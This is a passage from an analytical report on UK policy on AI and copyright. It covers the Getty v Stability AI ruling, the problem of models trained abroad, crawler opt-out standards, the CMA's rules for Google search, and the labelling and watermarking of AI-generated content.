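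The government replied on 27 August that its work would help it decide whether there was "an appropriate role for government", and that it was considering a duty like the one Phelan proposed. This reply was slightly more open to legislation than Baroness Lloyd's answer, but included no timetable. Officials were still considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, much the same questions the government had asked in its December 2024 consultation.

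## Models trained abroad and models built in Britain

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that happens there. Most large developers train their models outside the UK and then offer them to British users, so the copying and the use fall under different laws. A novelist might therefore have no case in a British court even if a future disclosure showed that an AI company had copied her book.

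### What a British photographer can challenge

Suppose an American company copies a Leeds photographer's pictures onto servers in Oregon, trains an image generator there, and sells the service to an advertising agency in London. The photographer can't use UK copyright law against the copying in Oregon. A lawyer told Pinsent Masons that international copyright conventions allow claims in the country where the copying took place, so she may be able to sue in the United States. But an American court would apply American law, including fair use, and she would need American lawyers.

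The agency's use of the service is also hard to challenge. Its staff type prompts into a website and receive pictures, while the model stays in Oregon, so nobody has imported anything. If the agency instead downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, she can at least try Getty Images' argument that the agency has imported an unlawful copy of her work.

She has a much stronger claim over copying done in London. UK law applies if the agency generates a picture that reproduces a substantial part of one of her photographs, or if it copies her portfolio onto its own machines to fine-tune the model. But most generated pictures don't closely resemble any single picture in the training data, and her main complaint is probably about the training.

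### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty sued Stability AI in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. It alleged that Stability had trained the first version on 12 million photographs, videos and illustrations from Getty's websites, 7.3 million of them copyright works, according to the law firm CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Getty claimed infringement of copyright, trade marks and database right, which protects investment in compiling a database. It also claimed passing off, meaning that Stability had misled people into connecting its product with Getty.

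Stability is registered in the UK and had developers there, but it trained the model on computers abroad. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) says this "single fact proved fatal" to the claim about training. Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the claim near the end of the trial in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that the database claim depended on the same acts and ended with it. According to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), Getty also dropped its claim that the model's outputs copied its pictures, after Stability took steps to block the relevant prompts.

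Getty's remaining copyright claim tried to get round the territorial limit. UK law forbids a business to import or deal in an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". For example, the law can reach a wholesaler who brings pirated books into the UK, even though it can't reach the publisher who printed them abroad. A foreign-made article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because nobody could have made the model in the UK without copying Getty's pictures.

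Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as an AI model, could be an "article" under the 1988 Act, but held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. Stable Diffusion's weights are numbers derived from training, and the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works (judgment quoted in Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*). The model is like an index compiled using a pirated edition of a novel, which does not contain the novel itself.

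Getty won only on trade marks, and narrowly, because early versions of the model had sometimes produced pictures with Getty or iStock watermarks.

The copyright ruling rests on the judge's findings about this particular model, and another model might have memorised whole works. A week after the ruling, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. OpenAI intended to appeal, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. A British claimant with similar evidence could distinguish her case from Getty's.

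The judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she thought had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software more generally (Tobitt, 2025). She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, Pinsent Masons reported.

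Lewis Silkin thought Getty's argument, if it succeeds, could make any generative model trained on unlicensed works an infringement when someone downloads it in the UK. A ruling for Getty would mainly affect models that anyone can download, including some from the developers who are most open about their training data. Companies that keep their models on foreign servers and sell access to them would be no worse off.

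Getty has also sued Stability in California, where it can challenge the training directly. A photographer with a few hundred pictures is unlikely to do the same. In a statement reported by Pinsent Masons, Getty complained that "even well-resourced companies" struggle to protect their works without transparency rules.

### A rule for every model on the UK market

The territorial problem is awkward for the Committee's whole programme. A disclosure duty that covered only training in the UK would apply to almost none of the largest models. Matthew Sinclair, speaking for the technology industry, told the Committee that because nobody was training models in the UK, "no one is filling out our transparency forms". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought the Committee's openness about the problem might be the most significant part of its report (Asokan, in *House of Lords Committee endorses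 licensing-first approach to AI and copyright*).

Rightsholders proposed attaching the duty to the sale of a model instead. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association compared AI to physical goods, which must meet UK standards wherever they are made. The Committee agreed that disclosure rules should in principle apply to every model available on the UK market.

The comparison with goods works well for disclosure. A rule that a company must describe its training data before selling a model in the UK regulates the sale, without deciding whether copying done abroad was lawful. The comparison works less well for copyright itself. The EU's AI Act requires companies to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs even when they train elsewhere, which Dr João Pedro Quintais has called a "product safety" approach. But Dr Adam Buick has pointed out that, under ordinary copyright principles, a developer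 that does all its copying in a country that permits it has not infringed copyright there or in the EU. A company could therefore avoid European copyright rules by collecting its data and training its models elsewhere, while developers who stayed in Europe would face the stricter rules.

Dr Alina Trapova of University College London suggested using unfair competition law to deal with models trained abroad. An AI company that sold a model in the UK after training it in ways that would infringe British copyright would have an unfair advantage over firms that had paid for licences. A law on unfair competition could address that advantage without applying British copyright abroad. She called the idea "ambitious" because the UK has long resisted a general law against unfair competition.

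Technology witnesses' first objection to disclosure rules was that companies would move their training abroad. Antony Walker of techUK imagined a lawyer advising a company to train in the US because the UK would require it to disclose its secrets and the US would not. This is a good argument against a disclosure duty on models trained in the UK, but it has little force against a duty on models sold there, because the company would have to disclose the same information wherever it trained.

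The second objection was that companies would keep their models out of the UK, which is a real risk of the rule the Committee preferred. Meta said that burdensome disclosure rules would discourage developers from "building and releasing their models". Guy Gadney, who runs the creative technology company Charismatic.ai, said overseas firms already got some frontier models weeks before British firms did, and that two weeks was a long time in his business. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained said that if a company had "stolen half the world's work", he was "perfectly fine with putting them off coming here".

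Newton-Rex's answer is fair in principle, but it would not help Gadney's company, which has done nothing wrong and would lose its tools. The risk of developers leaving probably depends on how much more the UK demands than the EU does. Developers already publish a summary for the EU, so they would be unlikely to leave if the UK asked for the same one. They might well leave if they had to list every work they had copied, because the UK is a much smaller market.

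The Committee asked ministers to design the rules so that British developors had as little reason as possible to move training abroad, and foreign developers had as little reason as possible to delay or withhold new models. It also suggested using public procurement, as Meredith had proposed. A government department could make disclosure, or compliance with UK copyright law, a condition of buying an AI service. The condition would be part of a contract, so it would apply wherever the developer had trained its model. But a company could decline the contract and keep selling to other customers, so procurement would work best on firms that want a lot of government business.

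### The government's answer on foreign models

In the March report, the UK government noted that some people wanted UK copyright law to apply to models trained overseas, but it did not take up the idea. For AI systems developed abroad, it proposed to keep monitoring "global developments and judicial outcomes". Any new enforcement measures would also have to be proportionate enough for the UK to get "the latest technology and innovation", which suggests that ministers took seriously the threat that developers would withhold models. Ministers would consider giving a regulator oversight of disclosure only if they first decided to legislate.

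In the Response, ministers raise the same concern as Walker, that disclosure duties could push training overseas, but the Committee had already proposed a rule that would largely avoid this. Ministers could have made a stronger reply by arguing that a market-wide rule might deprive British users of the best models. None of the summaries by the Society for Computers and Law, Slaughter and May or Wiggin mentions an answer on procurement.

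### Apertus and OLMo

The Committee also proposed that the UK depend less on foreign models. It wanted the government's work on "sovereign AI" to favour models that are governed in the UK and whose developers are open about the training data. It said rightsholders should be paid where no copyright exception covered the use of their work.

Ministers use the term more loosely, requiring only that the UK can "access, influence or control" how the most important AI technology is built and used. A guaranteed supply of an American model might count as access, even if nobody in Britain knew what was in its training data.

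The Committee cited two families of language models as evidence that open development is possible. The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training code, documentation and details of its datasets. Its developers used only publicly available data, mostly from large crawls of the web, and removed material from sites that refused AI crawlers in their robots.txt file, which gives crawlers instructions. If a site had begun to refuse AI crawlers after an old crawl copied its pages, they removed those pages too. They also filtered out personal data.

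The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes about as much about how it builds its OLMo models. It releases the weights, the training code, the software that prepares the data, and saved versions of the model from different stages of training, so outside researchers can study how the model developed as well as the final version. The Committee traced OLMo's training data to Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), much of it from the web. The Committee did not describe an opt-out filter like the Swiss one.

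A novelist could search training data like this for her book, which she can't do with most commercial models, but she might not have been asked or paid for its use. The Committee conceded that both projects had probably trained on many copyright works, and argued that openness should at least make it easier for the copyright owners to seek payment.

This seems inconsistent with the rest of the Committee's report. Apertus was trained on publicly available material unless the site had refused, which is how option 3 would have worked, and the Committee wanted ministers to rule that option out. Apertus shows that a developer can be honest about its data and respect opt-outs thoroughly, but not that anyone can build a competitive general-purpose model from licensed works, which the Committee's first "future" requires. If Getty wins its appeal, a British company that downloads Apertus could also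 face more legal risk than one that pays to use a model with undisclosed training data on an American server.

The Committee called such models "competitive" but gave no test results. They are competitive only with other open models of similar size. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the largest in the OLMo 3 series that the Committee cited has 32 billion. Both were behind the best commercial models when they appeared in 2025, and the leading companies have since released much stronger ones. Gadney thought the UK should support open or sovereign models built on properly paid-for material even if they did not immediately match the largest commercial systems.

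The gap may not matter for some purposes, such as sorting a publisher's archive, which does not need the most capable model. A film studio would find it harder to choose a British model over a far better American one. The Committee hopes to avoid "long-term dependence" on foreign models, which requires customers like the studio to choose the British one.

### The Sovereign AI Fund

Ministers have put money into British AI, but with a different aim from the Committee's. In a March statement published by the UK Parliament, they promised to launch a Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026 with £500 million "to build new UK AI businesses". The unit launched that month. Walker Morris described the money as investment and research funding for UK AI companies, and Baroness Keeley called it the Sovereign AI Fund.

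In her statement on the Response, Keeley said that the fund gave ministers the chance "to insist on enhanced transparency and respect for copyright" from the companies it supported. Her wording suggests that the fund probably did not already require both. Walker Morris's July account mentions no copyright condition either, though individual funding agreements could still include one.

The Response seems to have answered the recommendation on sovereign AI without accepting its main point. Slaughter and May wrote that the government replied to every recommendation, but their summary has no heading for this one. Wiggin listed sovereign AI among the Committee's five main recommendations, but none of the four pieces of work ministers promised concerns it. Walker Morris mentioned the £500 million fund in describing the Response, so ministers may well have offered it as their answer. If so, they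 agreed to support British AI companies but left out the Committee's requirement that those companies be open about their data and pay for it.

Keeley's proposal has a practical advantage over most of what the Committee asked for. Ministers could write conditions into a funding agreement without changing copyright law, and the conditions would bind the company even if it trained its model abroad. However, a British start-up that had to buy licences would have higher costs than foreign competitors that did not. Ministers could deal with this by letting companies spend part of the public money on licences. That would leave less for computing power and staff, but some of the licence money would go to British rightsholders.

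## Technical tools for refusing AI use of a work

The Swiss team behind Apertus could respect website owners' refusals because software could read them. A crawler may visit millions of pages, so nobody at the AI company reads the copyright notice on each one. Creators who want to refuse AI training therefore need a signal that software can read, attached to a website or to the work itself.

### Controls on a website

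Suppose the Leeds photographer keeps her best pictures in a folder of her website called "portfolio". She can place a text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site, with this rule in it:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /portfolio/
```

A photographer can add a rule to her website's robots.txt file barring GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training material, from her portfolio folder. GPTBot should read the file before it downloads anything else and follow the rule. The rule doesn't affect other crawlers, so she would have to find out each one's name and add it, including new ones as companies launched them. An asterisk in place of the name would cover every crawler, but it would also block the search engines through which clients find her.

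Engineers designed this system, the Robots Exclusion Protocol, to manage search engines. It covers which pages a crawler may visit, but not what the crawler's owner may do with them. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for the web, has produced a companion called TDMRep to support the EU's opt-out. The Committee explained that publishers can use it to reserve their data-mining rights and link to their licensing terms.

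Both systems are voluntary. The News Media Association told the government that some AI developers disguise their crawlers as reputable bots or human readers, switch between internet addresses, and get past the CAPTCHA tests that sites use to keep bots out.

A site owner can also block crawlers rather than request that they stay away. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare launched a service that blocks AI crawlers by default on the sites it hosts and lets owners admit them for particular purposes, such as training. The block works even on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, provided Cloudflare can recognise them.

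Blocking may also have a legal advantage. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects "effective technological measures" against circumvention, and a block is more likely to qualify than a robots.txt file, which crawlers can ignore. Creative organisations asked ministers to give machine-readable refusals the same legal protection, including criminal penalties for getting round them.

### How many sites refuse and which crawlers obey

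Many publishers now refuse AI crawlers. Cloudflare told the Committee that 78% of publishers fully blocked ChatGPT's crawler and 80% blocked Anthropic's. Cloudflare also reported, in a review of 2025 that the UK government cited in the March report, that robots.txt files shut out AI crawlers completely more often than any other crawlers. AI crawling increased fifteenfold that year.

These figures come from a company that sells blocking tools and are weak evidence about individuals. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre told the Committee that awareness of the tools was "extremely low". Most photographers can't employ someone to keep a robots.txt file up to date, as a newspaper can.

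Drawing on several studies, the Committee reported that most AI crawlers run by large companies respect robots.txt, but that some ignore it or disguise themselves. It gave no percentage. One of the studies it cited was *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, by Taein Kim and colleagues (2025).

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of "stealth crawling". Cloudflare had set up test websites that barred crawlers, and said Perplexity accessed them anyway by using undeclared names and changing its internet addresses. Perplexity disputed this.

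The finding that most large companies' crawlers obey is only partly reassuring. Researchers can easily count visits from crawlers that identify themselves, but may mistake a disguised crawler for a human reader, so their figures probably overstate compliance. A single crawler that disobeys can also copy the photographer's portfolio into a dataset that other developers then use.

### What happens to a reposted photograph

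Even if every crawler obeys the photographer's robots.txt file, a travel blogger could download her picture of Whitby harbour and post it on his own site, which doesn't block crawlers. A crawler could then copy the picture from there without breaking either site's rules.

Professor John Collomosse, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the Committee that preferences set on one site are "not going to move with" a work when someone reposts it elsewhere. Musicians have the same problem, because a song uploaded to one service soon appears on several others in different formats. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained pointed out that many creators' works appear mainly on platforms, which control the robots.txt file.

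The photographer could attach her refusal to the picture instead. C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for embedding signed metadata in media files. The metadata can record the picture's creator, any edits, and the owner's refusal of AI training. The signature is a cryptographic code that shows whether anyone has tampered with this information.

If the blogger copies the file unchanged, the copy includes the refusal. But many platforms remove metadata when a user uploads a picture, and a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata. The signature can expose a false entry but can't stop anyone deleting the whole record. OpenAI told the Committee that this made metadata "an unreliable mechanism for large-scale rights management".

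An invisible watermark stays in a picture even when a platform deletes the metadata, because software hides an identifier in the pixels by changing them slightly. A good watermark also survives resizing and compression, though heavy editing can destroy it. A watermark protects only copies made from the watermarked version, so it can't help with pictures that were already online before it was added.

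A fingerprint can help with those. Software calculates a code from the picture's content and looks for a match in a database. The fingerprint isn't stored in the file, so nobody can strip it out. But the software may miss a match if the blogger has cropped or altered the picture too much, and it may confuse two very similar photographs of the same harbour.

Collomosse recommended using all three together. A watermark or fingerprint identifies the blogger's copy, and a registry then supplies the missing metadata, including the refusal. Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, told the Committee that members of a government working group had called for this "triple-lock".

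The tool would work only if developers checked each picture and respected the result. The record labels' trade body, the BPI, thought developers should be responsible for checking, and told the UK government that recognition software had been used to remove copyright music from the training data for one model, Stable Audio Open. This suggests at least some developers can do such checks, though checking a dataset of billions of web pictures would be a much bigger job.

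The European Commission is studying a central registry of refusals, which could also save creators some work. Developers could check it for works already in their datasets, even if the metadata had been removed or changed. Artists can use Glaze and Nightshade, programs that subtly change a picture to make it harder for a model to learn from. These programs don't depend on developers' cooperation, but artists have to treat each picture before publishing it.

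These tools don't help novelists much, because anyone can paste a chapter into a plain text file, which has no standard place for metadata. OpenAI told the Committee that text was "the most technically challenging domain for provenance" and that checks for text watermarks often miss marked passages or flag unmarked ones. Microsoft described similar problems with software code.

### Standards that can state a price or a purpose

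Many rightsholders would let AI companies use their work for payment, but they can't signal this to a crawler with a simple refusal. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open standard published in December 2025, builds on robots.txt to let them state the terms on which a crawler may use a site or a single item. The photographer could, for example, let search engines index her pictures for free but require payment for training. Cloudflare is piloting a "pay per crawl" scheme that lets publishers charge an AI company each time its crawler requests a page.

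A crawler can ignore RSL terms, just as it can ignore robots.txt. Setting a price probably works best when the site also blocks crawlers that don't pay. The UK government gave the example of the discussion site Reddit, which stopped letting crawlers take its content freely and then made major licensing deals with OpenAI and Google. The photographer has far less content to withhold, so she is unlikely to get the same result.

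The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a way to refuse particular uses. Site owners could then allow all search crawlers and refuse all training crawlers without keeping a list of their names. The hardest question is how to treat retrieval. It resembles search because an AI system may link to the pages it looks up, but it can also give readers a reason not to visit them. The UK government reported in March 2026 that the IETF's working group had not agreed on this.

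### Refusing Google's AI without leaving its search results

Retrieval is a particular problem with Google because its main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI features in Search. These features include AI Overviews, summaries on the results page, and AI Mode, which answers questions at greater length.

Since 2023, Google has let site owners use a robots.txt setting called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of AI training. Google told the Committee that the setting doesn't affect a site's ranking in Search. But witnesses said publishers still could not refuse AI Overviews without risking their place in ordinary search results. Cloudflare found that only about 8% of publishers fully blocked Google's crawler, a tenth of the share that blocked Anthropic's. Blocking Google's crawler is riskier for most publishers because they depend on Google for readers.

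The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, took up the problem under a law that lets it set rules for the most powerful digital companies. In October 2025 it decided that Google had enough entrenched market power in search to qualify. On 3 June 2026 it imposed final rules on how Google treats publishers, the first it had imposed on any company under the law, according to Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*.

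The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out what Google has to do:

- Let publishers withhold their content from AI features in Search and from Google's other AI products. This applies to training, fine-tuning and the use of pages to answer questions.
- Let them keep individual pages or folders out of AI answers in Search.
- Not lower a publisher's ranking for refusing.
- Explain how it uses publishers' content, and give them figures on how often people see and click on it in AI features.
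- Take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately, with a clear way for users to reach the original.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher, so a photographer who does so can use Google's controls too. Most of Google's duties were due to take effect on 3 December 2026, and it has until 3 March 2027 to provide controls for individual pages.

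Google began testing a switch with some British site owners on the day of the decision, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide.

The News Media Association had asked for separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could block one and admit the other, but it did not get them. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better controls but cost more. Some publishers replied that separate crawlers would let them check Google's behaviour for themselves. However, they would see only which crawler had collected a page, not what Google did with it afterwards, so the CMA would have to inspect Google's systems either way.

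The CMA also decided not to require separate choices for training and for AI answers, so a newspaper that wants links in AI Overviews may have to accept training as well. Google had argued that separate choices would let publishers "free-ride" by keeping the traffic from AI answers while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. Many publishers wanted that combination, and the Committee had asked for clearer signals for each use.

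Google does not have to remove material that its models have already learned from. It may also keep using open-source datasets, even those containing pages whose owners have refused. The CMA reasoned that anyone can use such datasets. That makes sense for a competition regulator, since the datasets give Google no special advantage, but it doesn't help a photographer whose pictures are in one.

Even if a switch works perfectly, sites may lose too many visits by using it. A site that refuses gets no visits from Google's AI features, and InternetUA reported that more than 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month. Some publishers told the CMA that they might feel unable to refuse in practice and asked it to work faster on fair payment terms. The CMA promised to monitor whether publishers could get fair payment and to introduce further measures if needed. The Professional Publishers Association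 (PPA), which represents magazine publishers, welcomed the controls on fine-tuning and individual pages but complained that the CMA had rejected other key requests.

### Why the Committee rejected an opt-out law but wanted the tools

The Google rules are also an opt-out, but they are much easier to police than one covering every developer. They apply to a single company, which must report to the regulator every six months in the first year. They do not change copyright law, so a publisher that never finds the opt-out control should keep any legal claim it already had.

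Under option 3, if the blogger's copy of the photographer's picture carried no readable refusal, a developer could argue that it was free to train on the picture without her permission. If the law requires permission, as the Committee believed it does, the developer still needs a licence even after a platform has deleted her metadata. Tools that often fail are therefore much less dangerous under a licensing system than under an opt-out.

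The Committee found the present tools "fragmented, poorly understood" and too burdensome for individual creators, and said the tools were not an adequate basis for an opt-out law. But it called effective machine-readable controls "an essential component of any sustainable licensing regime", because rightsholders need to state their terms and developers need to know what they may use. The Committee was particularly hopeful about combining signed metadata, fingerprints and watermarks.

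Poor information about who holds the rights to a work also makes licensing harder. Oliver Ilott, a senior official in the science department, gave the Committee the example of a blog post that quotes from a novel. The post's metadata may name only the blogger, so a developer that wanted to pay everyone whose work it used would not know to pay the novelist.

OpenAI, Google and Meta told the Committee that robots.txt and TDMRep were simple, widely adopted and effective. Microsoft agreed that many publishers rely on robots.txt, but acknowledged that it was designed for web crawling, not for expressing preferences about AI.

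The practical case for robots.txt is good because a developer can read one file for a whole website far more easily than it can look up every picture, which matters most to start-ups. But the companies' argument is strongest for people who publish on their own sites and whose work stays there. It doesn't address Newton-Rex's point about creators who depend on platforms.

### The government's review of creators' control

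The government sided with most AI developers, who had warned against writing a particular standard into law because it might soon be out of date. In the Response, ministers said they would work with experts to support best practice and the adoption of "market-led tools and standards", according to Slaughter and May. In March the government had said that developing the tools was mainly a matter for the market, and that it would keep the need for regulation under review.

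That is a good reason not to make robots.txt compulsory by name, but Parliament could require developers to respect a list of recognised signals, which a regulator could update. Some members of the government's working group supported this kind of legislation. Best practice could help honest developers agree on a common signal, but it would do little to stop crawlers that are already disguised as human readers.

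Ministers also mentioned a possible legal role for the tools. If they introduced a narrower copyright exception, a court deciding whether a developer had accessed a work lawfully might consider whether the developer had followed good technical practice. That would give developers a reason to obey robots.txt. It could also bring back much of the opt-out problem, because a photographer who had set no signal might find it harder to object.

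The government's promised review of creators' control is also meant to cover standards and technical solutions. Wiggin noted that the review would help ministers decide whether there were gaps for the government to fill. In its August reply to Phelan's petition, the government still described the review as a commitment. It had not appeared by 13 October 2026, when Dame Caroline Dinenage wrote from the House of Commons to ask the minister for a publication date.

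## Labels on AI-generated content

Signed metadata and watermarks can record that a creator has refused AI training, or that AI made a file. The second use matters mostly to the people who see the file. Anna Ganley of the Society of Authors told the Committee that online retailers can list AI-generated "copycat" books without any sign of how they were made, leaving readers "duped and disappointed". No UK law requires a label on such books or any other AI-generated content, as the law firm RPC noted in *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026).

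### From the AI tool to the platform

Ofcom, the communications regulator, defines a label as a "visible and recognisable icon" that tells users about a risk or a characteristic of the content. Unlike a label, a machine-readable mark is invisible to people, who need software to find it.

Microsoft told the Committee that it attaches signed metadata to images made in Microsoft Designer with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. When someone posts one of these images on LinkedIn, the site reads the metadata and shows users that AI generated or modified the image. This works smoothly partly because Microsoft owns both Designer and LinkedIn.

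The agency will probably edit the picture first, perhaps to add a slogan. An editing program that supports the metadata standard can add the change to the signed record, but other programs may save a new file without the record. Many platforms also delete metadata. A watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive, but the platform must run the right detector. A detector that recognises only SynthID, Google's watermark, would miss another company's.

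Visible labels can be lost in other ways. OpenAI puts a visible and an invisible signal in every video from its Sora model, but someone may be able to crop or blur the visible one. Platforms that add their own labels usually display them beside the picture on the page, so the downloaded file doesn't include them.

South Korea's new labelling law requires AI services to use a visible logo or explanatory text for content shown within a platform. For content that users can download and share, they must provide either a notice people can perceive or metadata. Metadata is the weaker option because it works only if every later program and platform keeps it.

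### How a watermark in text works

Anthropic decided to watermark the words its Claude models generate because metadata is little use for text, as the law professor Lilian Edwards explained in CREATe's *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026).

A language model usually has several reasonable candidates for the next word and chooses among them partly at random. The watermark replaces some of that randomness with a pattern that a detector can recognise. In a simplified version, a secret key divides the candidates into two equal groups at each step, and the model picks from one group slightly more often. Ordinary writing would use words from that group about half the time.

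If the model chooses favoured words 60% of the time, a 400-word passage will contain about 240 of them, compared with about 200 in ordinary writing. Ordinary writing would reach 240 in fewer than one in 20,000 passages, so a count that high is fairly strong evidence that the model wrote the passage. But a 25-word caption from the model would contain only about 15, which ordinary writing reaches about one time in five.

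Editing weakens the signal too. If an author rewrites half of the 400 words, the expected number falls to 220, and about one in 40 passages of ordinary writing would reach that. A bookseller checking thousands of titles could not safely accuse anyone on that evidence.

### Songs, films and books made partly with AI

A watermark also can't show who did the creative work. Anthropic acknowledges that a detected mark "is not fully conclusive" and shows only that Claude may have processed the text. A novelist who writes a chapter herself and asks Claude to tidy it could get marked text back. Edwards reported that some fiction writers feared this would wreck their reputations.

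Labels that mark a work only as AI-generated or not also fit poorly with music and film that are partly AI-generated. A singer may write and perform a song but generate the drums with AI, and a documentary may contain one AI-generated battle scene. Such a label would either put that song in the same category as one generated entirely from a one-sentence prompt, or fail to tell listeners that the drums were generated. Witnesses to the Committee disagreed about whether a labelling law should cover such "AI-assisted" works.

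The Committee limited its proposed labelling duty to "wholly AI-generated" content. This would protect the singer and the novelist, but the recommendation does not define "wholly", so the seller of a copycat book could write a one-page preface and argue that the duty no longer applied.

The limit also fits badly with the Committee's concern about deepfakes. Someone can use AI to change one sentence in a genuine recording of a politician. The result isn't wholly AI-generated, and it is probably more convincing because most of it is real.

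Sam Hofman, a commercial still-life photographer, offered the Committee a more precise alternative to labels. He keeps a timestamped record of his creative decisions at each stage of an AI-assisted project, and he wanted a standard for attaching such records to the finished file. For music, a record like this could show whether AI generated the whole song or only the drums. It would take more work than a label, though, and few listeners would read it.

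### What the Committee asked for

The Committee wanted the government to support open, compatible standards for labels and provenance data, which records where a file came from and how people changed it. Industry and technical experts would lead the work. Because voluntary labelling might be inconsistent, the Committee said ministers should also consider laws placing duties on AI developers, service providers and online platforms. It said these laws should not require a particular technology, and that regulators should be able to issue guidance and encourage platforms to preserve provenance data.

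It matters who must label AI content because these businesses know different things. The AI company knows that its tool generated a file but not what happened to it afterwards. The platform sees the finished work but has to guess how it was made if the mark has gone. The British Copyright Council wanted the duty to fall on anyone who makes AI output available to consumers, which could include a small bookshop with no means of checking. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers wanted it to fall mainly on major platforms and AI providers. Her proposal seems more practical because these companies can add marks and build detectors.

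Google and Meta opposed a single legal standard for labels, as they did for refusal signals. Microsoft asked ministers not to require labels where they were "not yet feasible or effective", which is a reasonable concern for short pieces of text. The Committee's approach largely addresses Google and Meta's objection. It could also address Microsoft's if regulators set different expectations for videos than for captions in their guidance.

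CREATe, the Glasgow research centre, suggested focusing on authentic material instead of AI-generated content. Services might get legal privileges or other incentives to favour content whose origin can be independently checked. This avoids relying on deceptive people to label their own fakes. However, a photographer whose old pictures have no provenance data might become harder to find.

### Whether labels help people judge what they see

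The Committee took most of its evidence on labelling from Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2*. Ofcom found that users valued AI labels most where fake content could do more harm, as in politics, and that labels can encourage people to report harmful material. It also cited academic work from 2018, on misinformation generally, showing that first impressions are hard to change. This is an argument for labelling a video before someone watches it rather than correcting it later.

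Ofcom also found that 59% of users said they may not trust content with an AI label. This is a problem if the content is accurate. For example, if a charity used AI to illustrate a correct explanation of a vaccine, the label could make readers doubt the explanation. Google similarly told the Committee that AI-generated content can be honest and that people can deceive without AI.

The 59% figure comes from people describing how they might react, so it does not measure how often this happens. The Committee also gave neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. A better test would show people a mix of true and false posts, label some at random, and measure whether the labels helped people tell which were true.

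Creators want some of this distrust. The Committee hoped labels would support a premium for human-made work, and cited a Swiss government study that found growing appreciation of such work. The Society of Authors wanted labels to help readers avoid AI-generated copycat novels and buy the originals.

Ofcom also warns of the "implied truth effect", in which people assume that content without a label is authentic. Suppose a user sees 1,000 pictures, 300 of them AI-generated, and 200 of those are labelled. Of the 800 unlabelled pictures, 100 are AI-generated, or one in eight, compared with three in ten before labelling. The user has reason to trust an unlabelled picture somewhat more than before, but would be wrong to trust it completely. The 100 unlabelled AI-generated pictures are also likely to include the worst fakes, because people who want to deceive have the strongest reason to remove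 marks.

There is stronger evidence that the public wants labels than that labels work. In *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, Illingworth (2026) quotes government research that found mandatory labelling was "the single most consistent practical demand" at seven events for young people. This finding comes from the events, not from the 14,000 consultation replies in the title or the accompanying survey of more than 9,000 people aged 10 to 21. But the researchers had not put AI on the agenda, so they are unlikely to have prompted the demand.

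### The taskforce and the Online Safety Act

Ministers accepted that labels can help consumers and may protect against disinformation. But the March report favoured industry-led tools over immediate legislation, one of the few clear positions Simmons & Simmons found in it. In the Response, the government repeated its March promise of a taskforce and an autumn interim report, according to Slaughter and May.

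The government appears not to have set up the taskforce by 8 June. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the junior science minister Kanishka Narayan told the Commons that day that the government "will also establish" it. The Society for Computers and Law had reported in May that the government had already done so.

In an October letter from the House of Commons, Dame Caroline Dinenage asked how far ministers had got in setting up the taskforce and whether they still expected to publish the interim report that autumn. By early December the government had apparently published neither the report nor a list of members. The membership matters because AI companies, platforms and authors disagree about who should have to label AI-generated content, and a taskforce without booksellers or platforms could easily recommend labels that nobody displays.

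The government also cited the Online Safety Act 2023, which Narayan said requires the services it covers to tackle content that is illegal or harmful to children, including AI-generated content. The Act can therefore apply to an illegal deepfake, labelled or not. It does not help the buyer of a copycat novel, because being written by AI does not in itself make a novel illegal or harmful to children. The government expects to review the Act's effectiveness between 2028 and 2031.

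Some MPs want to move faster. A motion tabled on 1 June, UK Parliament's *AI content labelling* (2026), called mandatory labelling "straightforward, proportionate, and technically feasible" and received 31 signatures. Those claims are much easier to defend for video than for text.

### Ofcom and media literacy

The Committee did not think labels could work alone, so it wanted enforceable expectations on major platforms and AI providers to teach users what they can and can't infer from an AI label. It also asked ministers to explain how they and Ofcom would hold platforms to account. Users who understood that a missing label proves little would be less vulnerable to the implied truth effect.

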